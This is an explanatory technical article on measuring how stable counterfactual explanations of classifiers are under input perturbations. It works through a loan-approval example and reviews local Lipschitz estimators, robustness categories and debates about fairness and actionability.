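# Measuring the robustness of counterfactual explanations of neural networks by perturbing the input

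## Counterfactual explanations and the kinds of robustness asked of them

A counterfactual explanation of a model's decision is an altered version of the input that the model classifies differently. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed such explanations for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They gave the example of a borrower who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 a year but would have received it with £45,000. This explanation gives the borrower something to act on without requiring the lender to describe how the model works internally, which may involve millions of parameters.

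An explainer is a procedure that takes a model and an input and returns an explanation. With many explainers, a small shift in the input can move the counterfactual a long way. A common test for this is to shift the input slightly, run the explainer again and measure how far the counterfactual has moved.

### One applicant, two features

Suppose a loan applicant earns £40,000 a year and owes £10,000. The lender uses a classifier, a function that assigns every input to one of a fixed set of classes, here "approve" and "reject". The classifier subtracts twice the debt from the income and approves the applicant if the result is at least £30,000. For this applicant the result is £20,000, so the lender refuses the loan.

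On a plot of income against debt, the people who reach exactly £30,000 form a straight line, the decision boundary, where the model's decision switches from one class to the other. Every point on it or on its far side is a counterfactual for the applicant. The nearest one in straight-line (Euclidean) distance has an income of £42,000 and a debt of £6,000. The recommended change is the counterfactual minus the input, which here means earning £2,000 more and owing £4,000 less. Its length in thousands of pounds, √(2² + 4²) ≈ 4.5, is the counterfactual distance, which many papers call the cost. *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (Virgolin and Fracaros, 2022) instead calls the recommended change a "counterfactual explanation" and the altered input a "counterfactual example".

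The nearest counterfactual depends on the distance measure. Manhattan distance adds up the absolute changes, so the nearest counterfactual has £5,000 less debt and the same income (a distance of 5, against 10 for raising the income alone). Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each feature's change by its median absolute deviation, the typical gap between a feature's values and their median, so that a change counts for less in a feature that varies widely. If that deviation were £10,000 for incomes and £2,000 for debts, raising the income would give the nearer counterfactual, because an extra £10,000 of income would add a distance of 1 and £5,000 less debt would add 2.5.

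The general definition, from Leofante and Potyka (2023), in *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity*, covers any model $M$ and distance measure $d$:

$$\mathrm{cfd}(x) = \inf\{\, d(x,x') : M(x') \neq M(x) \,\}$$

The infimum (the greatest lower bound) is needed because a nearest counterfactual may not exist. An applicant whom the lender approved has no closest rejected point, because the boundary counts as approved and rejected points can lie arbitrarily close to it. Leofante and Potyka therefore also define approximate counterfactuals, whose distance from the input exceeds the infimum by at most a tolerance $\epsilon$. They note that in practice even exact optimisers typically find only approximate counterfactuals, because computers work at limited precision.

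### Two ways to pose the search

With a straight boundary, a line of algebra gives the nearest counterfactual. A neural network passes its input through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and its boundary can bend almost anywhere, so the explainer has to search. The first usual formulation minimises distance subject to a changed class:

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x,x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad M(x') \neq M(x)$$

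The second drops the hard condition and minimises a weighted sum of prediction loss and distance. In the version of Wachter and colleagues, $f$ is the model's numerical score and $y'$ the score wanted:

$$\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x,x')$$

In practice they solve for $x'$, raise $\lambda$, and repeat until the score is close enough to the target. The loan example shows why $\lambda$ has to rise. Let the target be the boundary itself and let $d$ be squared Euclidean distance. With $\lambda = 1$ the minimum falls at an income of about £41,670 and a debt of £6,670, which the lender still rejects. With $\lambda = 10$ it falls at £41,960 and £6,080, which the lender narrowly rejects. The minimum does not reach the boundary for any finite $\lambda$. A counterfactual is valid if the model puts it in the intended class, and because the weighted form does not guarantee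 this, users have to check. Papers also differ in which term they weight. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues, 2021) weights the distance, so a larger value keeps the counterfactual closer to the input, the reverse of its effect in the formula above.

Exact solvers work on the constrained form. Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, built one for networks of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is linear once each unit is fixed as on or off. The solver represents each unit's state by a variable that is 0 or 1, searches over the combinations, and is guaranteed to return the nearest counterfactual up to a set tolerance. Computing time can grow exponentially with the number of units. In practice, numerical errors on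 larger networks sometimes left the solver with no answer, or with one farther away than the minimum.

Gradient search works on the weighted form. It computes the slope of the weighted sum at a starting point, takes a small step downhill and repeats. It works with any differentiable model, including large networks. But it stops at a local minimum, a point lower than its surroundings that may not be the lowest overall, so Wachter and colleagues start from several random points and keep the best result. *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mishra, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) describes two applicants with slightly different incomes whose searches end in different local minima, one requiring a much larger change than the other. The model in that example had been deliberately trained to produce this effect. The choice of search matters for any stability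 test because when an exact solver's counterfactual jumps, the cause lies in the model and the distance measure, whereas with gradient search the search itself may be the cause.

### Explainers that look for more than the nearest point

Several explainers add a further aim to closeness, and three of these additions recur in the experiments on robustness.

DiCE, short for Diverse Counterfactual Explanations, returns a set of $k$ counterfactuals so that a person can choose among them. For the loan applicant, the set might include "pay off £5,000" and "earn £10,000 more". Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, define an objective that adds a weighted term for the average distance from the input to the average prediction loss over the set, then subtracts a weighted diversity term. The diversity term is the determinant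 of a matrix with entries $1/(1 + d(c_i,c_j))$, where $c_i$ and $c_j$ are members of the set. For two counterfactuals at distance $d$, it equals $1 - 1/(1+d)^2$, which is 0 when they coincide, 0.75 at distance 1, and close to 1 when they are far apart. DiCE minimises the objective by gradient descent from random starting points.

Mohammadi and colleagues compared DiCE with their exact solver on a network with two layers of ten neurons, setting the diversity weight to zero so that DiCE looked for a single counterfactual. DiCE's counterfactuals were farther from the inputs than the solver's, and it found none for 2 of 500 people in a census dataset. Its running time grew more slowly than the solver's on larger networks.

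Prototype-guided counterfactuals (Proto-CF) are designed to resemble real members of the class they move the input into. Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, give the example of a house that a model values below £500,000. Adding bedrooms without increasing the floor area may raise the valuation above that threshold, but the result does not resemble the houses that actually sell for more. Their method adds a loss term that pulls the search towards a prototype, a typical member of another class. If an encoder (a network that compresses an input into a short list of numbers) is available, the prototype is the average encoding of the members of that class closest to the input. Otherwise, the method uses a k-d tree, a search structure, to find a nearby training example of that class.

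A plausible counterfactual must lie where real data of the target class are dense. *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) adds this to the search as a constraint, requiring the estimated density of the target class at the counterfactual to reach a chosen threshold. Proto-CF only pulls the search toward dense regions, whereas the constraint rules out everything below the threshold, to the extent that the density estimate is accurate. Requiring plausibility usually moves the counterfactual farther from the input. If few of the lender's approved customers resemble someone with £42,000 and a £6,000 debt, the nearest plausible counterfactual might be £47,000 and £5,000, almost twice as far from the applicant.

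### Four kinds of robustness

"Robust" has several meanings in this literature, which the survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) sorts into four kinds. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) still follows this division. Below, $x'$ is the counterfactual for input $x$ under model $M$.

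| Robustness to | What differs | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| model changes | $M$ becomes a slightly different $M'$ | $M'(x') = M(x')$ |
| model multiplicity | several equally good models exist | $x'$ reverses the original decision under every model in a chosen subset |
| imprecise execution | the person reaches $x' + \sigma$ instead of $x'$ | $M(x' + \sigma) = M(x')$ |
| input changes | a similar input $x_2$ with the same decision replaces $x_1$ | $x_2'$ is close to $x_1'$ |

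The applicant who was advised to reach £42,000 with a £6,000 debt could follow that advice and still be refused if the lender retrained its model in the meantime. The advice leads to a result of £30,000, and the new model might approve only results of £31,000 or more. This is a failure of robustness to model changes, and nearest counterfactuals are very prone to it. Jiang, Marzari and colleagues (2025) give an example in *RobustX*, a software library for such tests, using a small network and 102 inputs. None of the exact nearest counterfactuals stayed valid under every small change to the network's parameters that the test allowed. A method designed for this kind of robustness scored 100%, but its counterfactuals were about twice as far away on average (6.03 against 2.95). Such percentages hold only for the changes that the tester considered. Partly for this reason, *Robust to Which Model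 Change?* (2026) finds that published scores are not comparable.

Even if the lender's model stays the same, a second model, trained on the same data and just as accurate, might subtract one and a half times the debt and require at least £34,000 for approval. It would reject both the applicant and the counterfactual, which reaches only £33,000, although the lender's model approves the counterfactual.

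A counterfactual can fail even when the model stays the same, because people may not follow the advice exactly. If the applicant reduces the debt to £6,200 instead of £6,000, they reach only £29,600 and are still rejected. Guyomard, Fessant and colleagues (2023), in *Generating robust counterfactual explanations*, describe a person whose salary rises by $199 when the advice was $200. If a counterfactual lies exactly on a straight boundary, half of all symmetric random errors lead to rejection.

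The counterfactual stops being valid in all three cases, and a margin helps in each. An income of £50,000 with a debt of £4,000 satisfies both the retrained model and the rival model and leaves room for small slips, but it is more than twice as far from the original input. With neural networks, a higher score is not always enough, because the class can change again nearby.

Robustness to input changes concerns how far the counterfactual moves when the input changes. Suppose a second applicant earns £40,500 and owes £10,000. The nearest counterfactual is now £42,400 and £6,200, so a shift of 0.5 in the input (in thousands of pounds) has moved the counterfactual by about 0.45. Now suppose the explainer instead returns a counterfactual in which the second applicant earns £50,000 and has the same debt. This is also valid, because it reaches exactly £30,000. Both applicants would get the loan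 by following their instructions, so a validity check would not detect a problem. Yet the two counterfactuals are 8.9 apart, about eighteen times the difference between the applicants. Adding a margin would not help, because pushing both counterfactuals equally far in the same direction leaves the gap between them unchanged.

Papers name these kinds of robustness inconsistently, which can mislead anyone comparing them. Guyomard and colleagues call the stability of counterfactuals for similar inputs "robustness to input perturbations" and use "robustness to counterfactual input changes" for imprecise execution. Leofante and Potyka call the latter "model robustness", although the model stays fixed. Guyomard and colleagues also describe a hybrid, which they attribute to Dominguez-Olmedo and co-workers, where the tester perturbs the input but checks validity rather than stability. It is safer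 to compare papers by what the tester perturbed and measured than by the names they use.

Robustness to input changes has received less attention than robustness to model changes. Jiang and colleagues' survey lists five methods aimed at input changes and eighteen aimed at model changes. The perturbation test measures robustness to input changes. Its measure is derived from a definition that David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola wrote in 2018 for feature attributions, which are explanations that weight each input feature by its contribution to the prediction.

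## The 2018 definition by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola

A feature attribution for the loan applicant could be +40 for income and −20 for debt, which add up to the classifier's result of 20 (in thousands of pounds). In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) asked how much such numbers change when the input changes so slightly that the prediction stays almost the same. They considered comparing attributions by eye too subjective, and infeasible for inputs with many features, so they used a measure of stability from calculus.

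### Local Lipschitz continuity

A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than some fixed multiple of the change in its input. The smallest multiple that works is the Lipschitz constant. The function $x^2$ has no such constant over the whole number line, because it keeps getting steeper, but it has one near any single point. For example, if $x$ moves from 3 by up to 0.1, the output changes by at most 6.1 times as much as $x$ does.

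Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use the local version. Let $f$ be the explainer, treated as a function that takes an input and returns a vector of numbers. It is locally Lipschitz if for every input $x_0$ there are a radius $\delta > 0$ and a constant $L$ such that

$$\|x - x_0\| < \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \|f(x) - f(x_0)\| \le L\,\|x - x_0\|$$

Both $\delta$ and $L$ can differ from one input to the next. Textbook definitions usually require the inequality to hold for every pair of points in the neighbourhood. This one only compares neighbours with $x_0$, which suits a test of one person's explanation.

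Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola chose a local notion because very different inputs need not have similar explanations. A lender may reasonably cite debt when refusing one applicant and income when refusing another with very different finances. A global constant would also depend on the least stable place in the input space, so it would give little information about the explanation a particular applicant received.

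### Two estimators

The constant $L$ is rarely known in advance, so the tester has to estimate it. The first estimator looks for the worst neighbour in a small ball $B_\epsilon(x_i)$ of radius $\epsilon$ around the input:

$$\hat{L}(x_i) = \max_{x_j \in B_\epsilon(x_i)} \frac{\|f(x_i) - f(x_j)\|_2}{\|x_i - x_j\|_2}$$

The published formula has "argmax" in place of "max". Taken literally, it would return the neighbour with the largest ratio instead of the ratio itself, but the scores in the paper are ratios.

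The maximum is hard to find. Most explainers are not differentiable end to end, so a search cannot follow the slope of the ratio, and it must compute a new explanation for every neighbour it tries. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the ratios computed so far and uses it to choose the next neighbour. The search stops after a fixed number of tries, so the true maximum may be higher than the estimate.

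The second estimator replaces the ball with real examples. If $X$ is a set of test inputs, the neighbours of $x_i$ are the members of $X$ within the radius:

$$\mathcal{N}_\epsilon(x_i) = \{x_j \in X : \|x_i - x_j\| \le \epsilon\}, \qquad \tilde{L}_X(x_i) = \max_{x_j \in \mathcal{N}_\epsilon(x_i)} \frac{\|f(x_i) - f(x_j)\|_2}{\|x_i - x_j\|_2}$$

This version is for discrete inputs, such as marital status, where a small continuous shift may not describe anything real. It also helps when the data barely vary in some directions, so that most points in a ball around an input would look unlike any real input. It needs no search, only the explanations of the test set. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call it weaker. It can detect instability only between examples in the sample, and an input with no other example within the radius gets no score.

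Neither formula requires the prediction to stay the same, although Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had in mind shifts that leave it unchanged. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of explanation metrics, lists their measure among those that require an unchanged prediction. The missing requirement matters because, as *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) points out, keeping the ratio below a threshold makes explanations insensitive to all small shifts, including those that change the prediction. A tester who wants to exclude shifts that change the prediction has to add the requirement.

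### What a value means

According to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, no single value of either estimate is ideal. A reasonable value depends on the application and the purpose of the explanation, so they used the estimates only to compare methods.

For example, one attribution for the loan classifier is the pair of coefficients it applies to income and debt, (1, −2). These are the same for every applicant, so the ratio is 0. Another attribution is the pair of contributions, (40, −20) for this applicant. If the debt rises by 1, its contribution changes by 2, so the ratio can reach 2. Both attributions describe the same linear model correctly. Multiplying every attribution by ten also multiplies the ratio by ten. A comparison between two explainers is therefore hard to interpret unless both return the same kind of quantity on the same scale.

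A low value does not by itself make an explainer good, because an explainer that returned the same attribution for every input would score 0, the best possible value.

### The experiments

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared seven attribution methods. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs for inputs near the one being explained. SHAP divides the prediction among the features using a game-theory rule for sharing a payoff. Occlusion hides parts of the input and records how the output changes. Saliency maps, gradient × input and integrated gradients use the network's gradients, while layerwise relevance propagation passes relevance scores back through its layers.

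| Data | Model explained | Explainers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points with two features | Linear support vector machine; two-layer neural network | LIME, SHAP | By eye |
| Benchmark tables from the UCI repository | Random forests | LIME, SHAP | Ball estimate at 200 test points (100 according to a figure caption) |
| COMPAS, a dataset on the risk of reoffending | Logistic regression | LIME, SHAP | Sample estimate over about 600 test examples |
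| MNIST, handwritten digits | Convolutional neural network | All seven | Ball estimate at 100 test points |
| ImageNet, photographs | ResNet, a deep neural network | Saliency maps in the published example | Ball estimate for a few images |

Only the two-layer network, the digit classifier and the ResNet were neural networks, so the results on the UCI and COMPAS data concern other kinds of model.

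The radius was 0.1 throughout. The search generated up to 200 explanations per input, but only up to 40 for LIME and SHAP, which take longer to compute. For convenience, it covered a box instead of a ball, so each feature could shift by up to 0.1 independently of the others. In a 784-pixel MNIST image, the corners of that box are at a Euclidean distance of 2.8 (0.1 × √784) from the centre. A test that uses a true ball of radius 0.1 therefore searches a much smaller neighbourhood.

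On the synthetic data, LIME and SHAP gave stable attributions for the linear model. For the two-layer network, their attributions varied considerably between some neighbouring points, and the two methods often disagreed. In the UCI experiments, the search found pairs of almost identical inputs with considerably different attributions.

For the digit classifier, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola first added random noise to an image. The probability of the predicted class barely changed, but the attributions changed considerably, especially those from LIME and occlusion. They then searched for worst-case neighbours, which changed the attributions from all seven methods, and LIME's the most. They explain LIME's result by the way it treats images, giving weights to a few patches of neighbouring pixels.

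The ResNet example is the most striking, but it is a single image. The network classified a photograph as a bull mastiff with a probability of 0.7308. After the search made mostly invisible changes to the photograph, the probability was 0.7307, but the saliency map looked very different. At this image size, the search took too much computation to run on a whole test set, so the experiment did not measure how often this happens.

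Overall, the methods that query the model from outside were less stable than those that use gradients. The smaller search budget for LIME and SHAP does not explain this, since a shorter search tends to find smaller maxima. Randomness may explain part of it, because both methods usually work from random samples and can return different attributions for the same input on two runs. The ratio counts these differences as instability and magnifies them when the two inputs are close together.

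*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) points out a difficulty specific to gradient methods. The gradient of a ReLU network can jump where a unit switches on or off. Two inputs on either side of the switch can be arbitrarily close while their gradients differ by a fixed amount, so the ratio of the gradient change to the distance has no upper limit. A jump of 1 across a gap of 0.01 gives 100, and across a gap of 0.001 it gives 1,000. A large estimate may therefore only mean that the search tried two inputs very close together. The paper instead proposes max-sensitivity, which is the largest change in the explanation within the radius, without dividing by the distance. It is finite if the explanation's values are bounded. Quantus, a software toolkit for testing explanations, lists both measures under robustness in its *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics.ipynb*.

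Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also raised the question of whether an explanation should be steadier than the model it explains, and found no absolute answer.

### A network trained to give stable explanations

In a companion paper, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, used a variant of the same idea to train networks. The prediction in such a network is a weighted sum,

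$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x)$$

Here $f$ is the model's output, no longer the explainer. Each $h_i(x)$ measures how strongly a concept is present in the input, such as a diagonal stroke in a handwritten digit, and $\theta_i(x)$ is the relevance score of that concept. Neural networks compute the relevance scores and, where the concepts are learned, the concepts too. If the scores were constant, this would be an ordinary linear model in the concepts. If they could vary freely, they would be no easier to interpret than any other neural network. The authors therefore require $\theta$ to be *locally difference-bounded* by $h$. For every $x_0$ there must be a $\delta > 0$ and an $L$ such that

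$$\|x - x_0\| < \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \|\theta(x) - \theta(x_0)\| \le L\,\|h(x) - h(x_0)\|$$

The definition differs from the local Lipschitz condition only on the right-hand side, which contains the change in the concepts instead of the change in the input. When the concepts are the input features, $h(x) = x$ and the two conditions are the same.

Enforcing this inequality directly is hard, so training uses a penalty instead:

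$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = \|\nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^\top J_x^h(x)\|$$

where $J_x^h$ is the matrix of derivatives of the concepts with respect to the input. By the product rule, the gradient of $f$ has two parts, one from changes in the concepts and one from changes in the relevance scores. The penalty subtracts the first part, so what remains is the effect on the output of changing scores. It is zero if the scores are constant around the input. It can also be zero if the scores change in ways that cancel out in the sum, so a low penalty does not guarantee stable scores. Training minimises the classification loss plus $\lambda$ times this penalty, and where the network has to learn its concepts, a further term keeps them informative about the input.

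The penalty lowered accuracy only slightly on MNIST, from 99.11% without it to 98.7% at the highest $\lambda$ tested. On COMPAS, a self-explaining network reached 82.02%, compared with 78.54% for logistic regression. Tests on COMPAS and a breast cancer dataset showed a trade-off between stability and accuracy as $\lambda$ varied, though the penalty often improved accuracy as well. Training with the penalty also made the network's explanations more consistent for two people in the COMPAS data who differed only in whether they were recorded as African American.

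To compare their networks with other explainers, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used the ball estimate with the change in $\theta$ as the numerator and the change in $h$ as the denominator. For methods that work on raw inputs, they divided by the change in the input, as before. The self-explaining networks were substantially more stable than all the other methods, but part of the difference may come from how the methods were compared. Relevance scores are coefficients, whereas some of the other methods return contributions, and in the loan example that difference alone changes the ratio from 0 to 2. The searches also differed, using gradients for the self-explaining networks and Bayesian optimisation for the other methods.

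A more serious problem is that the numerator of the estimate contains only the relevance scores, although the paper defines an explanation as the concepts together with their scores. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, attacked the concepts. They trained a self-explaining network with 12 concepts and altered the image of a 9 so that its concepts resembled those of a 2. The network still classified it as a 9, and the relevance scores hardly changed. The ratio cannot detect such an attack, and a large change in the concepts even lowers it, because that change is in the denominator.

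Zheng and colleagues found an even clearer case in PrototypeDL, a network that compares each input with learned prototypes and then applies fixed coefficients, so its local Lipschitz value is exactly 0 for every input. Yet a small alteration to an image of a 2 made a 0 the closest prototype, although the network still classified the image as a 2.

### From attributions to counterfactuals

In both 2018 papers the explanation is a vector of attributions or relevance scores, and neither paper tests a counterfactual explainer. Later work on counterfactuals does not always make this clear. For example, Xu and Wu (2024), in *Weak Robust Compatibility Between Learning Algorithms and Counterfactual Explanation Generation Algorithms*, credit Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola with the idea that counterfactuals are robust if a slight perturbation of the input changes them only slightly. They cite only the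 paper on self-explaining networks, in which $\theta$ is what must remain stable. Only the general idea comes from the 2018 work, not its application to counterfactuals.

In 2021, Artelt and colleagues wrote that the intuition and formalisation in the 2018 robustness paper had inspired their definition of local instability for counterfactuals. They defined it as the expected distance between the counterfactual of an input and that of a randomly perturbed copy. They cite a 2019 discussion by Thibault Laugel and co-workers for the earlier observation that counterfactuals can be unstable. *Unifying VXAI* likewise describes neighbourhood measures of this kind as originally proposed for feature attributions and "broadly transferable to other explanation types".

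A counterfactual is a point in the input space, so the original formula works unchanged with $f(x)$ as the counterfactual of $x$. The ratio becomes easier to interpret because both distances are in the same units. A value of 1 means that the counterfactual moved as far as the input, whereas it has no such meaning for attributions. For the loan classifier, the ratio for the nearest counterfactual in Euclidean distance is at most 1, which it reaches when the applicant moves parallel to the boundary. If the applicant moves straight towards the boundary, the counterfactual stays where it is and the ratio is 0.

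Later authors derived measures from the formula that are not interchangeable with it. Local instability does not divide by the size of the shift, so a smaller shift can lower it without changing the ratio. When the applicant's income rose by 0.5, the counterfactual moved by about 0.45, a ratio of 0.89. Had the income risen by only 0.05, the distance would have fallen to 0.045, but the ratio would still have been 0.89. Xu and Wu weight the distance between the two counterfactuals by a decreasing function of the distance between the inputs, then integrate over the ball. They note that the weight $1/d$ gives the familiar notion of robustness. This version contains the same ratio as the 2018 estimator, but it adds up the ratios of all neighbours instead of taking the largest, so a few very unstable neighbours may have little effect on the total.

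### How researchers use the estimate now

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, use the ratio to score SHAP attributions. Their classifier assigns each input to a class according to its seven nearest training examples, so it is not a neural network. They set the radius to 0.1 and estimate the maximum from 30 samples in the ball. They credit both settings to the 2018 robustness paper, but only the radius comes from it. The original search used 200 explanations per input, or 40 for SHAP, and chose each neighbour based on the previous results. The difference can affect the score, because if the explanation changes sharply for one neighbour in fifty, 30 independent random draws will miss all such neighbours about 55% of the time.

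Zhu and colleagues tested whether attributions are less stable where the classes overlap. They excluded the 30% of inputs for which the model most lacked training data. On nine of ten UCI datasets, one of their measures of overlap then correlated positively with the ratio, with rank correlations from 0.18 to 0.68. For counterfactuals, they used the distance from each input to the closest training example of another class instead of the ratio, and treated a short distance as a sign of stability. That distance limits how far the counterfactual can move after a small shift in the input, but it does not measure the movement. A distant counterfactual can also be stable, as it is for an applicant far from a straight decision boundary.

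Researchers still analyse the stability of neural network attributions in Lipschitz terms. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, propose a method with a setting that controls how evenly it spreads the attribution over the features. A higher setting tightens their theoretical bound on one source of instability, but makes it harder to tell important features from unimportant ones. Across eleven image classifiers, they report attributions about 47 times as stable on average as those of the next-best method. They also tested how well the attributions ranked the features that matter to the model, and the method did about as well as its strongest competitors. This second test matters because attributions can become more stable simply by becoming less informative.

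For counterfactuals, tscf-eval's *Source code for tscf_eval.evaluator.metrics.stability* documents a "Lipschitz-like" robustness metric that compares an input with its nearest neighbours, much as the 2018 sample estimator does. *CONFEX* (2025), which proposes a counterfactual explainer that accounts for the model's uncertainty, instead perturbs the input at random within a small neighbourhood. It calls the resulting change in the counterfactual "sensitivity" and uses "stability" for a test that perturbs the counterfactual itself. It computes the sensitivity score from four neighbours for each of 25 test points. If one neighbour in fifty makes the counterfactual jump, four random draws will miss it about 92% of the time.

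## Whether similar inputs should receive similar counterfactuals

A perturbation test counts a large change in the counterfactual as a fault. In the loan example, a £500 difference in income moved the target from £42,000 with a £6,000 debt to £50,000 with a £10,000 debt. Whether such a jump matters depends on what the explanations are for, so an evaluator has to decide that before running the test.

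### Explanations as justifications

Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, argued that robustness is desirable to the extent that we want explanations to reflect real patterns in the world. Jiang and colleagues cite this paper for the view that explanations are easier to justify if they do not differ radically between similar inputs. But Hancox-Li's argument about justification mainly concerns model multiplicity. In the paper's example, an organisation picks one of a hundred equally accurate models and gives people only that model's explanation. Someone refused credit is likely to take the explanation as a justification, and may feel that the lender withheld crucial information by not mentioning the alternatives. The argument extends to similar inputs only by analogy. An applicant who learns that a near-identical applicant got different advice also learns that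 their own advice was one of several possibilities.

Hancox-Li does discuss small input shifts, using the 2018 experiments on LIME and SHAP, and raises measurement error as one concern. Data have limited precision, and an error too small to affect the decision could change the explanation drastically. This applies to counterfactuals too, but the harm depends on how the lender words the advice. Suppose the second applicant really earns £40,000 and the lender recorded £40,500 by mistake. Advice to reach £50,000 still works, because the model gives the same answer for that point whoever reaches it, but advice to earn £9,500 more would leave the applicant £500 short.

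Hancox-Li also doubts that unstable explanations capture how the model works. This doubt is reasonable for methods that approximate the model with a simpler one, but it hardly applies to counterfactuals, because anyone with access to the model can check them by running it.

Similar events in the world normally have similar explanations, except in chaotic systems, so unstable explanations may also fail to reflect real patterns. How much this matters for counterfactuals depends on who is using them. A loan applicant needs to know what the lender's model will accept, even if the model is peculiar. An analyst who uses counterfactuals to learn why borrowers repay has a much better reason to require stability.

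### Using an explanation away from the original input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argued that an explanation meant to be valid around a point should stay roughly constant there, and that someone could then use it in place of the model to predict what the model does nearby.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe how a loan applicant might generalise in this way. A bank refuses a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account, and advises her to raise the balance to $14,000. She might infer that other people in their early thirties with similar salaries and low balances would also get the loan after saving about $10,000 more. Günther and colleagues offer this as a plausible assumption, not as an experimental finding. They call the corresponding property stability around the input. It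 requires a box around the input $x_0$ in which every point $x$ satisfies

$$f(x) < t \le f(x + (x_C - x_0))$$

where $f$ is the model's score, $t$ the threshold for approval and $x_C$ the counterfactual. In other words, the model rejects everyone in the box and would accept all of them after the same recommended change.

A perturbation test runs the explainer again for each neighbour, so it does not measure whether the same change would work for all of them. Earning £2,000 more and owing £4,000 less would also get the loan for the applicant on £40,500, whatever the explainer recommends to that person. But it would fail for someone who earns £39,900 and has the same debt, so this counterfactual does not meet the condition. Adding a margin by raising the target income from £42,000 to £43,000 would cover people who earn up to £500 less and owe up to £250 more. If the worry is that people will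 wrongly generalise from one explanation, this condition is a more direct check than the distance between counterfactuals.

Günther and colleagues propose that providers attach a card stating where the explanation holds, instead of requiring every counterfactual to be stable. Their example uses a decision tree trained on German credit data. One applicant's card contains the advice to save 100 DM and states that similar applicants get the same advice if they are younger than 26.5, have no checking account and have savings below 100 DM.

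One person's input can also change as they follow the advice. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations*, warn that someone may work towards one counterfactual, then receive a very different one and find their earlier effort futile. This risk is smaller than it sounds if the solver is exact and the model hasn't changed. Suppose the first applicant pays off £4,000 of debt and asks again. The nearest counterfactual is now £400 more income and £800 less debt, which differs from the original plan but is closer than the £2,000 income rise that remained. The original target still works too. Effort is more likely to be wasted when the explainer's search is inexact, because the new advice can then be harder to follow than the old, or when the model has changed.

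### Fairness, location and cost

Individual fairness means treating similar people similarly, and researchers usually apply it to predictions. Artelt and colleagues apply it to explanations, and consider a counterfactual less fair when its local instability is larger. They conclude that the robustness and individual fairness of counterfactuals are "basically the same".

In one example, a lender refuses two financially similar applicants, then tells one to raise their monthly income slightly and the other to raise it a lot and make further changes. This seems unfair because the second applicant has the harder task, but local instability does not measure difficulty. In their survey, Jiang and colleagues likewise distinguish fairness, which requires that people who are similar apart from protected features receive counterfactuals that are similarly hard to achieve, from robustness, which concerns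 only where the counterfactuals lie.

Different advice can be equally demanding. Suppose that earning £2,000 more is as hard as paying off £1,000 of debt. The lender could tell the first applicant to pay off £5,000 and the second to earn £9,500 more, which is as hard as paying off £4,750. The two tasks are nearly equal in difficulty, yet the counterfactuals are 11.2 apart (in thousands of pounds), about 22 times the difference between the applicants. This would count as a serious problem in a stability test, although neither applicant is noticeably worse off.

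Similar advice can also demand more of some people than of others. Warren, Keane and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI*, illustrate their method with people who a model predicts earn less than $50,000 a year. The method gives everyone in a group the same target, here 50 working hours a week. Tom, who works 43 hours, would have to add 7, while Joe, who works 22, would have to add 28.

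For very similar inputs, low instability limits the difference in cost, because by the triangle inequality two costs can differ by no more than the distance between the inputs plus the distance between the counterfactuals. But similar costs do not imply similar counterfactuals. If an exact solver finds the nearest counterfactuals for two inputs with the same prediction, their costs never differ by more than the distance between the inputs, because each input's counterfactual is also valid for the other. A score based on cost would therefore not reveal the instability, however far apart the counterfactuals were.

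All of this assumes that closer counterfactuals are easier to act on, and the evidence for that is weak. In a pilot with 20 crowd workers, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that people's preferred counterfactual matched the one chosen by proximity in only 63.81% of cases. In a second study, 41 participants faced credit application scenarios, and a model of user preferences based on this study predicted their choices with 84.37% accuracy. Two applicants with identical records may also face different obstacles, for instance if one can work overtime and the other is on a fixed pay scale. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) cites research in which users preferred personalised plans to generic ones. This is a reason to let advice differ between people with similar inputs.

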